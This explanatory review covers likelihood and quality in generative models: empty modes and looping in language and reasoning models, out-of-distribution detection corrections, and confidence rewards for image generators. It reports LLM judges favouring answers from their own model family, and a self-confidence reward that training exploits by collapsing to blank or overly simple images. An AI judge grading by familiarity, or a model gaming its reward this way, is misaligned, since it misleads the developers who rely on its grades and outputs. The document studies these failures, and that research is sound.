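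The results for stories from GPT-2 were modest. The average human rating was 4.15 for one setting of locally typical sampling and 4.13 for another. Plain random sampling also scored 4.13, and stories by people scored 4.12, with standard errors of 0.02. Locally typical sampling produced less repetition than some settings of nucleus sampling, but about as much as the best one. The experiment shows that a sampler can avoid very probable tokens without losing quality, but it gives little reason to think that readers prefer the result.

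### What would remain in a perfect model

Even a model that reproduced the distribution of human text exactly would give long texts lower probabilities than short ones, and generic answers higher probabilities than specific ones. "I don't know" fits almost any question, as Zhang and colleagues note. If 5 per cent of human replies to a question were "I don't know", and the other 95 per cent were spread evenly over 1,000 specific replies, the model would correctly make "I don't know" about 50 times as probable as any other reply.

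Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023), in *MAP's not dead yet*, show that even a perfect model can have a useless mode. They imagine a scientific paper for which $2^{100}$ different abstracts would be equally good. If one training example in a trillion contains one of ten bad outputs, such as a blank, each bad output has a probability of $10^{-13}$, while each good abstract has a probability of about $8 \times 10^{-31}$. The mode of a model that learns these frequencies exactly is a bad output, yet the model produces a bad output only once in a trillion samples. For a short sentence with 20 good translations, a bad output would be the mode only if more than a third of the training examples were bad.

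This may explain the empty translations. The counts of Eikema and Aziz imply that their models produce an empty translation about once in every 3,000 to 12,000 samples. If translations in the training data were blank or missing at that rate, a perfect model would reproduce them, and the empty translation would be the mode for any sentence with enough good translations. Yoshida and colleagues found a matching pattern in a Chinese-to-English model. Empty translations were less probable for longer sentences, but their probability fell more slowly than the number of valid translations grew. The researchers also searched for the most probable translation of each fixed length up to 12 tokens. These were nearly always fluent once the length allowed a complete sentence, so good texts can be just below a bad mode in probability.

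Other errors have the opposite effect. Suppose the training data are stories of 100 words in which each word has a 10 per cent chance of a spelling mistake. Samples from a perfect model contain ten mistakes on average, and only 0.003 per cent contain none. (Yoshida and colleagues give $10^{-100}$ for this, which is the probability that every word is misspelt.) But the most probable story has no mistakes, because the correct spelling is the most likely choice for each word. Searching for probable text therefore removes errors that can take many forms, while exposing errors that always look the same.

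Some of the effects show that a model is flawed. Random samples from a perfect model would have the same average log-probability as human text, but GPT-2's samples had a perplexity of 22.73, compared with 12.38 for human text. GPT-2 evidently gives too much probability to unlikely tokens, which is why cutting them off improves its text. A model can be correct to predict that a phrase repeated many times will appear again, since real documents contain lists and refrains. But it has learned something wrong if it starts loops far more often than the same decoding method would when applied to the distribution of its training data.

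### Instruction-tuned and reasoning models

Training a model to follow instructions makes empty modes less common. Yoshida and colleagues ran exact search on 1,000 instructions with LLaMA-7B, a general language model from 2023, and with Alpaca and Guanaco, two versions tuned to answer users. The mode was empty for 70.7 per cent of the instructions with LLaMA, 16 per cent with Alpaca and 7.7 per cent with Guanaco. The tuned models had other poor modes, and Guanaco's was often a piece of the prompt. Open-ended questions were more likely to have an empty mode than those with one clear answer, as the argument about the number of good answers predicts.

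Loops have returned in reasoning models, which write long chains of intermediate steps before answering. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested several of these models on AIME, an American high-school mathematics contest, at different temperatures. A temperature below 1 makes likely tokens even more likely, and at 0 the model always picks the most likely token, which is called greedy decoding. All the reasoning models looped at low temperatures, whereas several ordinary instruction-tuned models looped little. At temperature 0, OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30 per cent of its answers, compared with 4 per cent for the larger model whose answers it had learned from. The models looped more often on hard problems than on easy ones.

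Pipis and colleagues conclude that learning errors are a major cause of looping, because a student that had copied its teacher perfectly would loop no more than the teacher. In their example, the training data take a useful next step 70 per cent of the time and go back to the start 30 per cent. If the model can't tell which of five possible steps is the useful one, it gives each a probability of 14 per cent. Going back is then the most probable choice, so greedy decoding goes back every time. Small models they trained on a path-finding puzzle with these proportions looped in this way.

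Raising the temperature removes most loops, but the students' answers remain longer than the teacher's, so the underlying error persists. Model providers usually recommend temperatures between 0.6 and 1, according to *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026). *Breaking the Likelihood Trap* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that language models still often repeat themselves and use dull vocabulary in open-ended writing.

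The evidence is less discouraging for tasks with a correct answer. Zenn and Geiping (2026), in *When are likely answers right?*, compared eight decoding methods on models from the Qwen and Olmo families, before and after instruction tuning. Settings that gave more probable answers did not reliably give more correct ones. Among 32 answers to the same prompt, the correlation between probability and correctness averaged about zero on five of six benchmarks and was positive only on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems. On the other five, probability was uninformative about correctness, which is a milder problem than the most probable answers being the worst.

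There is also a mathematical reason to expect a conflict between probability and quality after tuning, even if the tuning is perfect. *A Probability–Quality Trade-off in Aligned Language Models* (2024) derives it from the fact that an ideally tuned model's log-probability for a text is the original model's plus a multiple of the reward, up to a constant. Large batches of samples from the tuned model all have nearly the same average log-probability under it, so a batch with a higher average under the original model must have a lower average reward. This result concerns probability under the original model, so it doesn't imply that the tuned model's own most probable answers are bad.

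### Judges that prefer probable text

Developers often use one language model to grade another's answers. If a judge prefers text that it finds probable, likelihood can unintentionally affect the grades. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Who Judges Matters* with four model families: Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi. Judges from each family compared answers from every pair of families, in both orders, for 194 prompts. No judge graded its own answers. To avoid mistaking good answers for favouritism, Awuni and colleagues checked whether a family's answers did better with that family's judge than with the other three.

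Judges from all four model families preferred answers from their own family, by 6.7 percentage points on average. They also assigned these answers a higher average probability per token, about 0.50, against 0.25 for answers from other families. Adjusting for likelihood reduced the estimated preference by 61 per cent, whereas adjusting for human opinions of the answers did not reduce it. This doesn't prove that likelihood causes the preference, because models from one family have much else in common.

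Other experiments suggest that likelihood only partly explains judges' preferences. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) compared answers in different languages and found correlations of only −0.3 to −0.4 between a judge's preference and the difference in log perplexity. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that judges still favoured their own answers among the quarter they found most predictable, clearly on programming problems (a ratio of 1.48, where 1 means no preference) but hardly at all on medical ones (1.03). In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), scores for identical texts changed with the label that named their author, an effect that the text's predictability cannot explain.

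An answer can be predictable to a judge because it is short or repetitive, or because it has the style of the judge's training data, so a preference for probable text is not necessarily a preference for simple text. Awuni and colleagues adjusted for the length of the answers, and the family preference remained.

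## Can the effect of complexity be tested for or subtracted?

Most attempts to remove the bias toward simple inputs come from out-of-distribution detection, where the bias first caused problems. Researchers usually measure success by AUROC, the probability that the detector scores a random foreign input as more foreign than a random familiar one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Serrà and colleagues measured only 0.083 when they used the plain likelihood of a Glow trained on CIFAR-10 to detect SVHN house numbers.

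### Testing for a typical likelihood

A foreign image can score too high as well as too low, so one remedy is to reject both. In *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, Nalisnick and colleagues do this for a batch of $M$ images. They compare the batch's average negative log-likelihood with the model's entropy $H$:

$$\hat\epsilon = \left|\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} -\log p(x_m) \;-\; H\right|$$

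If $\hat\epsilon$ exceeds a threshold, the batch counts as foreign.

Neural networks have no formula for $H$, so the researchers estimate it by averaging over the training images. This gave much better detection than the more obvious method of averaging over the model's own samples. They set the threshold by bootstrap, drawing many random batches of $M$ images from a reserve of familiar images that the model has not trained on. They calculate $\hat\epsilon$ for each batch and choose the value that 99 per cent of the batches stay below, so about one familiar batch in a hundred causes a false alarm.

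With a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged 42 per cent of batches of two house numbers and every batch of ten. It needs batches because the likelihoods of single photographs vary widely. If the code lengths of CIFAR-10 photographs are roughly normal, with a standard deviation of 0.6 bits per dimension, the 99 per cent threshold is 1.55 bits per dimension from the mean for one image, 1.09 for the average of two and 0.49 for the average of ten. The average code length of house numbers is about 1.07 bits per dimension shorter than that of the photographs, so a single house number usually passes, a pair fails about half the time, and a batch of ten almost always fails.

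Serrà and colleagues tried a version for single images that measures how far each log-likelihood is from the average. It reached an AUROC of 0.845 on house numbers but only 0.458 on celebrity faces, whose likelihoods are close to those of CIFAR-10. (Elsewhere they list the batch test at 0.420 in a table of AUROC values. That number is the 42 per cent detection rate at 1 per cent false alarms, so the table makes the test look worse than it is.)

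Larger batches don't help when foreign images have the same average likelihood as familiar ones. A PixelCNN trained on pictures of clothing assigns almost the same range of likelihoods to NotMNIST, a set of letters in many fonts. The test flagged 1 per cent of the letter batches, whether they held 2, 10 or 25 images. For a Glow trained on celebrity faces, the average likelihood of a whole set of CIFAR images was even closer to the expected value than that of unseen faces. The outcome depends on the model as well as the data, since the test caught 99 per cent of letter pairs when it used a variational autoencoder trained on the same clothing.

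A mixed batch can also pass the test by accident. The Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 assigns house numbers 2.389 bits per dimension and random noise 15.773, so a batch of 92 house-number images and 8 noise images averages 3.46, almost exactly the average for CIFAR-10 photographs.

The likelihood may discard useful information. A test based on the model's gradients detected every batch of ten NotMNIST letters, which PixelCNN's likelihood had failed to detect, but the gradient test did worse than the typicality test on handwritten digits. Another variant drops the stretching term of a flow and checks only whether the image's Gaussian point $z$ lies at the usual distance from the centre. It detected 35 per cent of batches of 25 house numbers. *Out of Distribution Detection With Reconstruction Error and Typicality Based Penalty* (2023) attributes this variant's weakness to the information it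 loses about the input.

### Subtracting the compressed file size

Serrà and colleagues instead correct each image's score for its complexity. They compress the image without loss, divide the file size in bits by the number of pixel values to get $L(x)$, and subtract:

$$S(x) = -\log_2 p(x) - L(x)$$

Both terms are in bits per dimension, and a higher $S$ means the image is less like the training data. A compressor is a rough model of images, because a file of $n$ bits corresponds to a probability of $2^{-n}$. $S$ is therefore a log-likelihood ratio between a general model of images and one trained on a particular kind of image. If $S$ is positive, the general compressor encodes the image in fewer bits than the trained model does.

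For example, the CIFAR-10 Glow needs 0.589 bits per dimension for a flat grey image and 3.464 for an average photograph, so by likelihood the grey image looks more familiar. Suppose the compressor needs 0.1 bits for the grey image and 4.5 for the photograph:

| Image | Bits under the model | Bits in the file | $S$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat grey | 0.589 | 0.1 | 0.489 |
| Photograph | 3.464 | 4.5 | −1.036 |

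The ranking has reversed, as it will whenever the photograph's file is more than 2.875 bits per dimension larger than the grey image's.

The correction helped on nearly all the foreign collections, but by how much depended on the compressor. These are AUROC values for a Glow trained on CIFAR-10:

| Foreign images | Likelihood alone | PNG | JPEG2000 | FLIF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 0.083 | 0.787 | 0.974 | 0.950 |
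| Celebrity faces | 0.621 | 0.794 | 0.701 | 0.863 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.582 | 0.683 | 0.757 | 0.736 |
| TinyImageNet | 0.663 | 0.710 | 0.875 | 0.716 |

FLIF almost always produced the smallest files, so it is the best approximation to an ideal compressor, yet JPEG2000 did better on three of these four collections. The order reversed when the model had trained on clothing and the foreign images were handwritten digits. The AUROC was then 0.997 with FLIF, 0.841 with PNG and 0.493 with JPEG2000, which is no better than guessing. This is probably because a compressor that uses too many bits on small, sharp-edged digits subtracts too much from their score, which makes them look familiar again. The correction's effect also depends on the generative model. With PixelCNN++ and FLIF, it lowered the AUROC for TinyImageNet from 0.642 to 0.589.

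Equal weights make sense only if both terms use the same unit. Serrà and colleagues say they use bits, but their PixelCNN++ averages 2.21 per pixel value on CIFAR-10, while Dalal and colleagues measured 2.92 bits with the same architecture. The 2.21 would be more plausible in nats, since it would then equal 3.19 bits. If it is in nats and the same numbers went into $S$, the correction gave file size 1.44 times its proper weight.

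### Comparing with a background model

A second neural network can take the place of the compressor. Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, start from the idea that an input has a background part $x_B$, such as the black area around an object, and a semantic part $x_S$, the object itself. If the two are independent, the likelihood is a product, $p(x) = p(x_B)\,p(x_S)$. With a main model $p$ and a background model $b$, the log ratio splits into two terms:

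$$\log\frac{p(x)}{b(x)} = \log\frac{p(x_B)}{b(x_B)} + \log\frac{p(x_S)}{b(x_S)}$$

If both models predict the background equally well, the first term is zero and the log ratio depends only on the object. Nobody has to mark which pixels belong to which part, because with autoregressive models, the log ratio is a sum of one term per pixel, and the term is zero wherever both models predict the pixel equally well.

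Suppose a picture of a shirt has 700 background pixels, and the main model and the background model both give each one probability 0.99. The main model gives each of the other 84 pixels probability 0.3, while the background model gives each 0.1. A handwritten digit has 750 background pixels, again at 0.99, and 34 others at 0.1 under both models. The main model's log-likelihood is −108 for the shirt and −86 for the digit, so the digit looks more familiar. But the log ratio of the main model's likelihood to the background model's is $84 \times \log 3 = 92$ for the shirt and 0 for the digit.

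Ren and colleagues train a model of the background alone by using the same architecture on damaged data. They give each pixel or letter a fixed chance, usually 10 to 20 per cent, of being replaced with a different random one, which destroys objects but preserves general statistics. Some versions also penalize large weights. They choose these settings using a separate set of foreign inputs, though simulated ones can also work.

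The cancellation cannot be exact, so some reward for plain areas remains. A model trained with a tenth of the pixels replaced should give even a perfectly predictable pixel a probability of only about 0.9, compared with 0.99 in the main model. The difference in log-likelihood is 0.095 per pixel, or about 71 over the digit's 750 background pixels and 67 over the shirt's 700.

For the third test in the table below, Ren and colleagues trained a model on 250-letter DNA fragments from ten classes of bacteria discovered before 2011, and tested it on classes discovered after 2016. The likelihood of a fragment depended heavily on its share of the letters G and C, which varies widely between bacteria. The share of black pixels had a similar effect in the clothing images, where its correlation with likelihood was 0.85.

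| Training data | Foreign data | AUROC, likelihood | AUROC, ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing | Handwritten digits | 0.089 | 0.994 |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 0.095 | 0.931 |
| Known bacteria | Later discoveries | 0.626 | 0.755 |

The gain on bacteria is smaller but perhaps more meaningful, because the task is realistic and the unfamiliar classes are often close relatives of the familiar ones. Twenty classifiers together reached 0.695.

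Ren and colleagues also trained a classifier to tell original images from damaged ones. In theory, an ideal classifier of this kind calculates the same ratio, but theirs reached only 0.455 on digits against clothing. The ratio's success therefore depends on how the two generative models extrapolate to images unlike any they trained on, which the decomposition into background and object does not explain.

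Other ratios use different reference models. Bomatter and colleagues briefly describe one method that trains the model further on the test input itself, then compares the likelihoods before and after.

### Comparing noise levels in a diffusion model

In *Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, Goodier and Campbell (2023) compute both terms of a ratio with a single diffusion model. At low noise levels, the model's denoising error depends mostly on fine detail, because noise is harder to spot in fur than on a flat surface, whether or not the model has seen such an image before. At high noise levels, only the image's overall layout is left to help the model remove the noise.

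The low-noise errors can therefore serve as the background model. With $T$ noise levels and a cut-off $k$, Goodier and Campbell calculate

$$\mathcal{L}^{<k} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{t<k} w(t)\,\|\hat\epsilon_t - \epsilon\|_1, \qquad \mathrm{CCLR} = \mathcal{L}^{<k} - \mathcal{L}^{<T}$$

where CCLR stands for complexity-corrected likelihood ratio, and a low value means a foreign image. If a photograph has an average error of 0.50 at low noise and 0.30 overall, its CCLR is 0.20. A house number with errors of 0.35 and 0.25 has a lower overall error, and so looks more likely, but its CCLR is only 0.10.

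This score is only loosely a likelihood ratio, because the likelihood bound uses squared errors with prescribed weights, while the score uses absolute errors with weights that rise steadily with noise.

For a model trained on clothing, the AUROC against digits rose from 0.784 for the full error to 1.000 with $k$ at a third of $T$ or less. For CIFAR-10 against house numbers, it rose only from 0.941 to at most 0.964. Goodier and Campbell call the 0.941 surprisingly good, but it seems inconsistent with their finding that the house numbers had smaller errors than the photographs. If large errors are taken as the sign of a foreign image, the AUROC should be far below 0.5. Kamkari and colleagues measured 0.064 for a diffusion model's likelihood on this pair, and 1 minus 0.064 is 0.936, close to 0.941. Goodier and Campbell's figure therefore probably comes from treating small errors as the sign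 instead, which makes sense only if one already knows what the foreign images look like. The true improvement would then be much larger than reported.

### Two thresholds instead of one score

Kamkari and colleagues keep likelihood as it is and add a second check. They attribute the bias to simple foreign images lying in regions that have high density but so few directions of variation that they hold almost no probability. Their method first rejects any image whose likelihood is below a threshold. It then estimates the local intrinsic dimension of each remaining image, which is the number of directions in which the image can vary, and rejects the image if that number is too low.

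For a flow, the method computes the matrix of derivatives of the map from noise to image. Each singular value of this matrix measures how far the image moves when the noise changes in one direction, and the estimate is the number of singular values above a cut-off. For a diffusion model, the method adds slight noise to the image many times and records the direction in which the model would push each noisy copy. These pushes point back toward the surface of plausible images, so subtracting the number of independent pushes from the number of pixel values gives the dimension of that surface.

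Kamkari and colleagues adjust the cut-off until the average estimate on training images agrees with one calculated from each image's nearest neighbours. With a tiny fixed cut-off instead, the AUROC for a flow trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on house numbers fell from 0.936 to 0.730.

They also tested the other corrections, each on the same trained model as their own method, and in both directions. The earlier papers had mostly reported the hard direction, in which the foreign images are the simpler ones. The columns show the training data followed by the foreign data:

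| Score | CIFAR-10, SVHN | SVHN, CIFAR-10 | Clothing, digits | Digits, clothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flow: likelihood | 0.063 | 0.987 | 0.073 | 1.000 |
| Flow: minus file size | 0.835 | 0.771 | 0.939 | 0.945 |
| Flow: background ratio | 0.299 | 0.302 | 0.666 | 0.944 |
| Flow: two thresholds | 0.936 | 0.987 | 0.951 | 1.000 |
| Diffusion: likelihood | 0.064 | 0.996 | 0.240 | 0.996 |
| Diffusion: noise-level ratio | 0.829 | 0.326 | 0.781 | 0.224 |
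| Diffusion: two thresholds | 0.944 | 0.996 | 0.912 | 0.996 |

All three ratios replace likelihood's bias toward simple images with a bias toward complex ones, so they do worse than plain likelihood when the training data are the simpler set. A model trained on house numbers correctly gives photographs a low likelihood, but photographs also have large files, and subtracting the file size cancels much of the difference.

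The background ratio scores only 0.299 on house numbers here, compared with 0.931 in the original paper. Kamkari and colleagues used a flow, whereas Ren and colleagues used PixelCNN++, so the method seems to depend heavily on the architecture. The noise-level ratio is also an adaptation to a different kind of diffusion model.

The results for two thresholds look better than they are. To calculate an AUROC, Kamkari and colleagues try many pairs of thresholds and, for each rate of false alarms, keep the pair that catches the most foreign images. Some pairs switch off one of the checks, so the result cannot be worse than the better check alone. In all eight cases in the table, the two scores are equal to three decimals. For example, intrinsic dimension alone matches the combined score of 0.936 for the CIFAR-10 flow on house numbers, and likelihood alone matches the 0.987 for the house-number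 flow on CIFAR-10. This amounts to using the foreign images to choose the better check for each task. A user without such images would have to set both thresholds from the training data, for instance at the lowest 1 per cent of each measure. This could still work well, because the two checks catch different inputs, but the table doesn't measure it.

The method also has little information for telling foreign images from the training images when the two are similar in both likelihood and dimension. With a flow trained on CIFAR-10, it scored 0.655 on celebrity faces and 0.562 on CIFAR-100.

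Adding a second measurement has also helped with data other than images. *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Molecular Complexes via Diffusion Models for Irregular Graphs* (2025) describes a diffusion model of proteins bound to other molecules. Its likelihoods ranked unfamiliar protein families sensibly in eight of nine datasets, but wrongly made a dataset of simple interactions look familiar. Adding geometric features of the path between each input and pure noise corrected the error.

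### The test of a JPEG correction

Lu and colleagues object that such corrections can improve detection while largely preserving the preference for simple images. They report a Glow score with a JPEG correction modelled on that of Serrà and colleagues. When this corrected score was used to rank the CIFAR-10 test photographs, the ranking still had a correlation of 0.96 with JPEG simplicity and 0.98 with the ranking by PixelCNN++.

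This would be a serious problem for the correction if Lu and colleagues applied it in the same way, but they may not have. They define "JPEG complexity" as minus the file length, so larger values mean simpler images, and they call the corrected score "Glow+JPEG complexity". Taken literally, that sum subtracts the file length from the log-likelihood, whereas the original correction, written so that higher means more familiar, adds it. Their paper gives no formula, unit or weight for its version.

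Suppose a plain image has a log-likelihood of −2.0 bits per dimension and a file of 3.0, and a busy image has −4.5 and 6.0:

| Score (higher means more familiar) | Plain | Busy |
|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood | −2.0 | −4.5 |
| Plus file length in bits | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Plus file length in bytes | −1.6 | −3.8 |
| Minus file length in bits | −5.0 | −10.5 |

Only the second row applies the correction as intended, which moves the busy image ahead. Using bytes instead of bits corrects in the right direction but by too little to change the order, and the score in the last row rewards simplicity twice.

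The published correlations point to the last case. Uncorrected PixelCNN++ has a correlation of 0.90 with JPEG simplicity. If Glow ranks the photographs about as PixelCNN++ does, mixing in enough JPEG simplicity to lower the agreement with PixelCNN++ to 0.98 would raise the correlation with simplicity to about 0.97. Under the same assumption, removing simplicity to the same extent would lower that correlation to about 0.80. The reported correlation with simplicity is 0.96, close to the first figure. This isn't proof, because Lu and colleagues don't report how uncorrected Glow correlates with JPEG simplicity, and Glow may rank the photographs differently.

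JPEG is also a poor choice for this purpose because it is lossy. It saves space by discarding fine detail, so its file length doesn't include all the bits counted in the likelihood. Serrà and colleagues require a lossless compressor for this reason.

The 0.96 is therefore weak evidence about whether the original correction works. Kamkari and colleagues present stronger evidence against it, though they found the opposite problem, that it overcorrects when the foreign images are complex. The general warning from Lu and colleagues still holds, because a score can separate two collections well and still rank the images within each one largely by simplicity. Repeating their test with a lossless compressor, the right sign and several weights would settle the question.

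### Foreign images and bad images

These methods are meant to recognize images from another source, and none of the five papers compares its score with human ratings of quality. A sharp photograph of a house number is foreign to a CIFAR-10 model, but it isn't a bad picture. AUROC measures how well a score separates two collections of images, not whether the score is higher for a sharp photograph of a familiar subject, such as a dog, than for a blurred version of the same photograph.

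The typicality test is the least suited to judging quality, because it treats all likelihoods close to the average as equally good. It can detect when a batch of outputs has become too simple on average. The double threshold can detect when a single image is too simple and identify the likely fault, which is too few directions of variation. But neither can be used to tell which of two acceptable images is better.

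In the experiments of Ren and colleagues, the clothing pictures with the highest ratios are prototypical shirts and bags that stand out clearly from the background. Those with the lowest include striped dresses and sandals with high straps. The ratio no longer favours black pixels, but it does favour conventional designs, even though a picture of a striped dress is no worse than one of a plain shirt.

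A quality score would also have to work on the model's own outputs. Kamkari and colleagues repeated their tests with generated images in place of real ones. For a flow trained on clothing, subtracting file size gave an AUROC of 0.044, so handwritten digits nearly always scored as more familiar than the clothes the model had generated. The background ratio reached 1.000 on that task but only 0.299 when images generated by a CIFAR-10 flow were compared with house numbers.

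A ratio's weaknesses would matter more if it were used as a training reward. A detector only scores the images it is given, but training can push a model toward the images that score best. With a compression-corrected score, those would be images that the model predicts easily but the compressor can't shrink much. Smooth shading can have this property, because a neural network can learn to continue a gentle curve that a simple compressor stores almost value by value.

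## What happens when an image generator is rewarded for its own confidence?

In *Improving Text-to-Image Generation with Intrinsic Self-Confidence Rewards*, Kim and Cho (2026) train a text-to-image generator by rewarding it for being confident. In *IRIS*, Chen, Ban and colleagues (2026, first posted 2025) instead reward one for being uncertain. Both groups report better images.

### Rewarding accurate denoising

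Kim and Cho call their method SOLACE. Their main experiments use Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, a flow-matching model with 2.5 billion parameters. The compressed representations it generates are called latents. A round of training goes like this:

1. The model generates 16 latents for the same prompt, each from different starting noise.
2. The method mixes each latent $z_0$ with fresh Gaussian noise $\epsilon$ to get $z_t = (1-t)\,z_0 + t\,\epsilon$. It uses eight noise samples at each of five noise levels $t$.
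3. From $z_t$ and the prompt, the model predicts the velocity $v$, the direction from the image to the noise. Adding $z_0$ gives an estimate of the noise, $\hat\epsilon = v + z_0$.
4. A small error gives a high score:

$$S_t = -\log\left(\frac{1}{8}\sum_{m=1}^{8}\|\hat\epsilon_m - \epsilon_m\|^2 + \delta\right)$$

5. The method puts the scores from the five noise levels on a common scale and averages them. GRPO uses this average as the reward.

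The constant $\delta$ is one millionth and only avoids taking the logarithm of zero. Since the true velocity is $\epsilon - z_0$, the error in the noise estimate equals the error in the predicted velocity, which flow-matching models are trained to minimize on real images. SOLACE measures this error on the model's own images and reinforces the images with the smallest error.

The likelihood bound for diffusion models is made up of similar errors, and Rao and Moyer found that such errors are smaller for images with small file sizes. This suggests that SOLACE would favour simple images.

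Kim and Cho expected this reward to favour realistic images that match the prompt, because the model was trained on many captioned pictures. To check, they sampled from the same model in three ways. With 10 denoising steps and no classifier-free guidance, the average confidence was 0.31. Guidance raised it to 0.52, and doubling the number of steps raised it to 0.98. The images improved in the same order. This shows that confidence can distinguish a bad sampling method from a good one. But GRPO compares images produced by the same method for the same prompt, which this check didn't test.

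### The reported gains

Two of the tests measure whether an image matches its prompt. GenEval uses an object detector to check objects, counts, colours and positions. The text-rendering test uses a program to read the words in the image and compare them with the requested ones. After SOLACE training, the GenEval score rose from 0.65 to 0.71 and the text score from 0.61 to 0.67. These scores are about as good as those of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, which has more than three times as many parameters.

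Scores from four models that predict human preferences hardly changed after training. Three rose slightly and one fell slightly, and Kim and Cho acknowledge that confidence doesn't align strongly with human preference. Their user study looks better. Forty people gave about 3,600 answers comparing images from before and after training, with "same" as a third option. They chose the SOLACE image as more realistic and appealing 59.0 per cent of the time on one set of prompts and 50.6 per cent on another.

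SOLACE's results depend on its training prompts, which were long and specified the exact text to draw. When Kim and Cho instead used looser prompts written by users of an image generator, GenEval still rose to 0.70, but ImageReward, one of the preference scores, fell from 0.84 to 0.65.

Results for other generators are mixed. FLUX.1-Dev improved at drawing text, from 0.61 to 0.65, but stayed at 0.66 on GenEval. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large rose from 0.51 to 0.58 on GenEval, although its published score is 0.71. SDXL, an older diffusion model, rose from 0.23 to 0.25, while the paper's main results list it at 0.55. The last two models evidently started from settings that gave much worse images than usual, so part of their gain may have come from compensating for those settings.

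### Blank images and the safeguards against them

When Kim and Cho trained all the denoising steps, the model often collapsed into blank or textureless images. Its confidence surged before the images lost their content. The formula explains why. If every latent were the same known constant, the model could subtract it from $z_t$ and recover the noise exactly. This would give a score of 13.8, the highest that $\delta$ allows, compared with about 1 for ordinary images.

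The main safeguard is to train only the last 60 per cent of the generation steps. By then the image's layout has largely formed, which probably makes it harder to turn the whole picture into a blank. The method also keeps guidance on while the model generates images, because training collapsed without it, but turns guidance off when computing the confidence score. With guidance on for both, the text score ended at 0.59, slightly below the untrained model's.

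Kim and Cho found that the KL penalty doesn't prevent collapse by itself. Another option is to compute the scores with a frozen copy of the original model, so that the scorer can't change along with the images. This avoided severe over-optimization, but the text score stayed at 0.61 and GenEval reached only 0.69.

Even with the safeguards, training seems sensitive to its settings. Raising the group size from 16 to 32 images reduced GenEval to 0.61, the text score to 0.51 and ImageReward to 0.16, all below the untrained model's scores. Kim and Cho attribute this to each batch having fewer different prompts.

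In a test of whether the standard version of SOLACE makes images more alike, the average difference among 64 images per prompt stayed about the same. On prompts with rare combinations of concepts, a score for how well the image matches the text also barely changed, from 0.2752 to 0.2746.

### What confidence tracks among images of one prompt

Lee, Kim and Choi (2026), in *CANDOR*, measured the reward in the setting where GRPO uses it. For every test prompt, they generated 16 images with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium before fine-tuning. They calculated each image's SOLACE confidence score and used its PNG file size as a measure of complexity. They then took pairs of images from the same prompt in which one was more correct, and calculated the fraction of pairs in which that image also had the higher confidence score. Guessing would give 0.5.

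| Measured within each prompt's images | GenEval prompts | Text-rendering prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of confidence with file size | −0.75 | −0.74 |
| Share of pairs where the more correct image has higher confidence | 0.48 | 0.51 |
| Share of pairs where the more correct image has the larger file | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Correlation of confidence with the same score computed without the prompt | 0.999 | 0.999 |

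A correlation of −0.75 means that file size accounts for about 56 per cent of the variation in confidence. Both are almost useless for predicting which image is correct, so picking the simpler of two images does little immediate harm. The harm accumulates over repeated updates, because each one makes simple images a little more common and nothing in the reward counteracts this.

The last row of the table is the most damaging for SOLACE. On a fixed set of images, Lee and colleagues found an average log error of −1.0035 with the prompt and −0.9834 without it, so the prompt reduces the error by only about 2 per cent. Kim and Cho argue that computing confidence with the prompt reduces the risk of rewarding images that are probable regardless of the prompt, but a score that barely changes without the prompt can't offer much protection. A likely reason for the small difference is that SOLACE measures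 errors in the later half of the denoising schedule, when much of the picture is already visible through the noise and the prompt adds little information.

The figures in the table come from images made with a guidance scale of 7.0, which is used for testing, but SOLACE trains at 4.5. At that lower scale, on a separate set of training prompts, confidence ranked the more correct image higher in 55.0 per cent of GenEval pairs and 52.2 per cent of text pairs. Confidence therefore provides some useful signal during training, at least for GenEval prompts, but it is weak. The correlation between confidence and file size was still −0.72 for GenEval prompts and −0.65 for text prompts.

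These results are consistent with Kim and Cho's check of the three sampling methods. A badly sampled image may have leftover noise or broken detail that makes it hard to denoise, and better sampling removes these faults. When all the images come from the same reasonably good sampler, most of the remaining variation in confidence reflects how much detail they have.

### Why do the two papers disagree?

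Lee and colleagues also tested the model Kim and Cho released. The first two columns of numbers below are from Kim and Cho's evaluation, and the last two are from Lee and colleagues' repeat of it.

| Score | Original, before SOLACE | Original, after | Repeat, before SOLACE | Repeat, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenEval | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.687 | 0.692 |
| Text rendering | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.626 | 0.626 |
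| CLIPScore (match to prompt) | 0.282 | 0.288 | 0.284 | 0.285 |
| HPSv2.1 (preference) | 0.279 | 0.278 | 0.283 | 0.276 |
| ImageReward (preference) | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.86 |

In the repeat, the released model is about as good as the untrained one, and slightly worse on the two preference scores. GenEval uses 553 prompts with four images each, which gives a sampling error of roughly 0.01. Chance could easily explain the difference of 0.005 in the repeat, but not the original difference of 0.06.

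Much of the disagreement is about the untrained model, which scored higher in the repeat. The guidance scale may partly explain this. Kim and Cho say in their text that they made test images at a scale of 7.0, but their list of settings gives 4.5 for both training and evaluation. In the tests by Lee and colleagues, raising the scale from 4.5 to 7.0 improved the untrained model's text score from 0.577 to 0.626 and its GenEval score from 0.671 to 0.687. Using different scales for the trained and untrained models could therefore produce most of the reported gain in text rendering, but only about a quarter of the gain on GenEval. There is no direct evidence that Kim and Cho did this.

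The same problem affects the SOLACE paper's claim that the method repairs damage done by other rewards. The paper tested SOLACE on a version of Stable Diffusion that others had trained on PickScore, a model of human preferences. SOLACE raised its GenEval score from 0.54 to 0.77. When Lee and colleagues evaluated the same PickScore version, it already scored 0.75, so there was little damage to repair, and it scored 0.72 after SOLACE.

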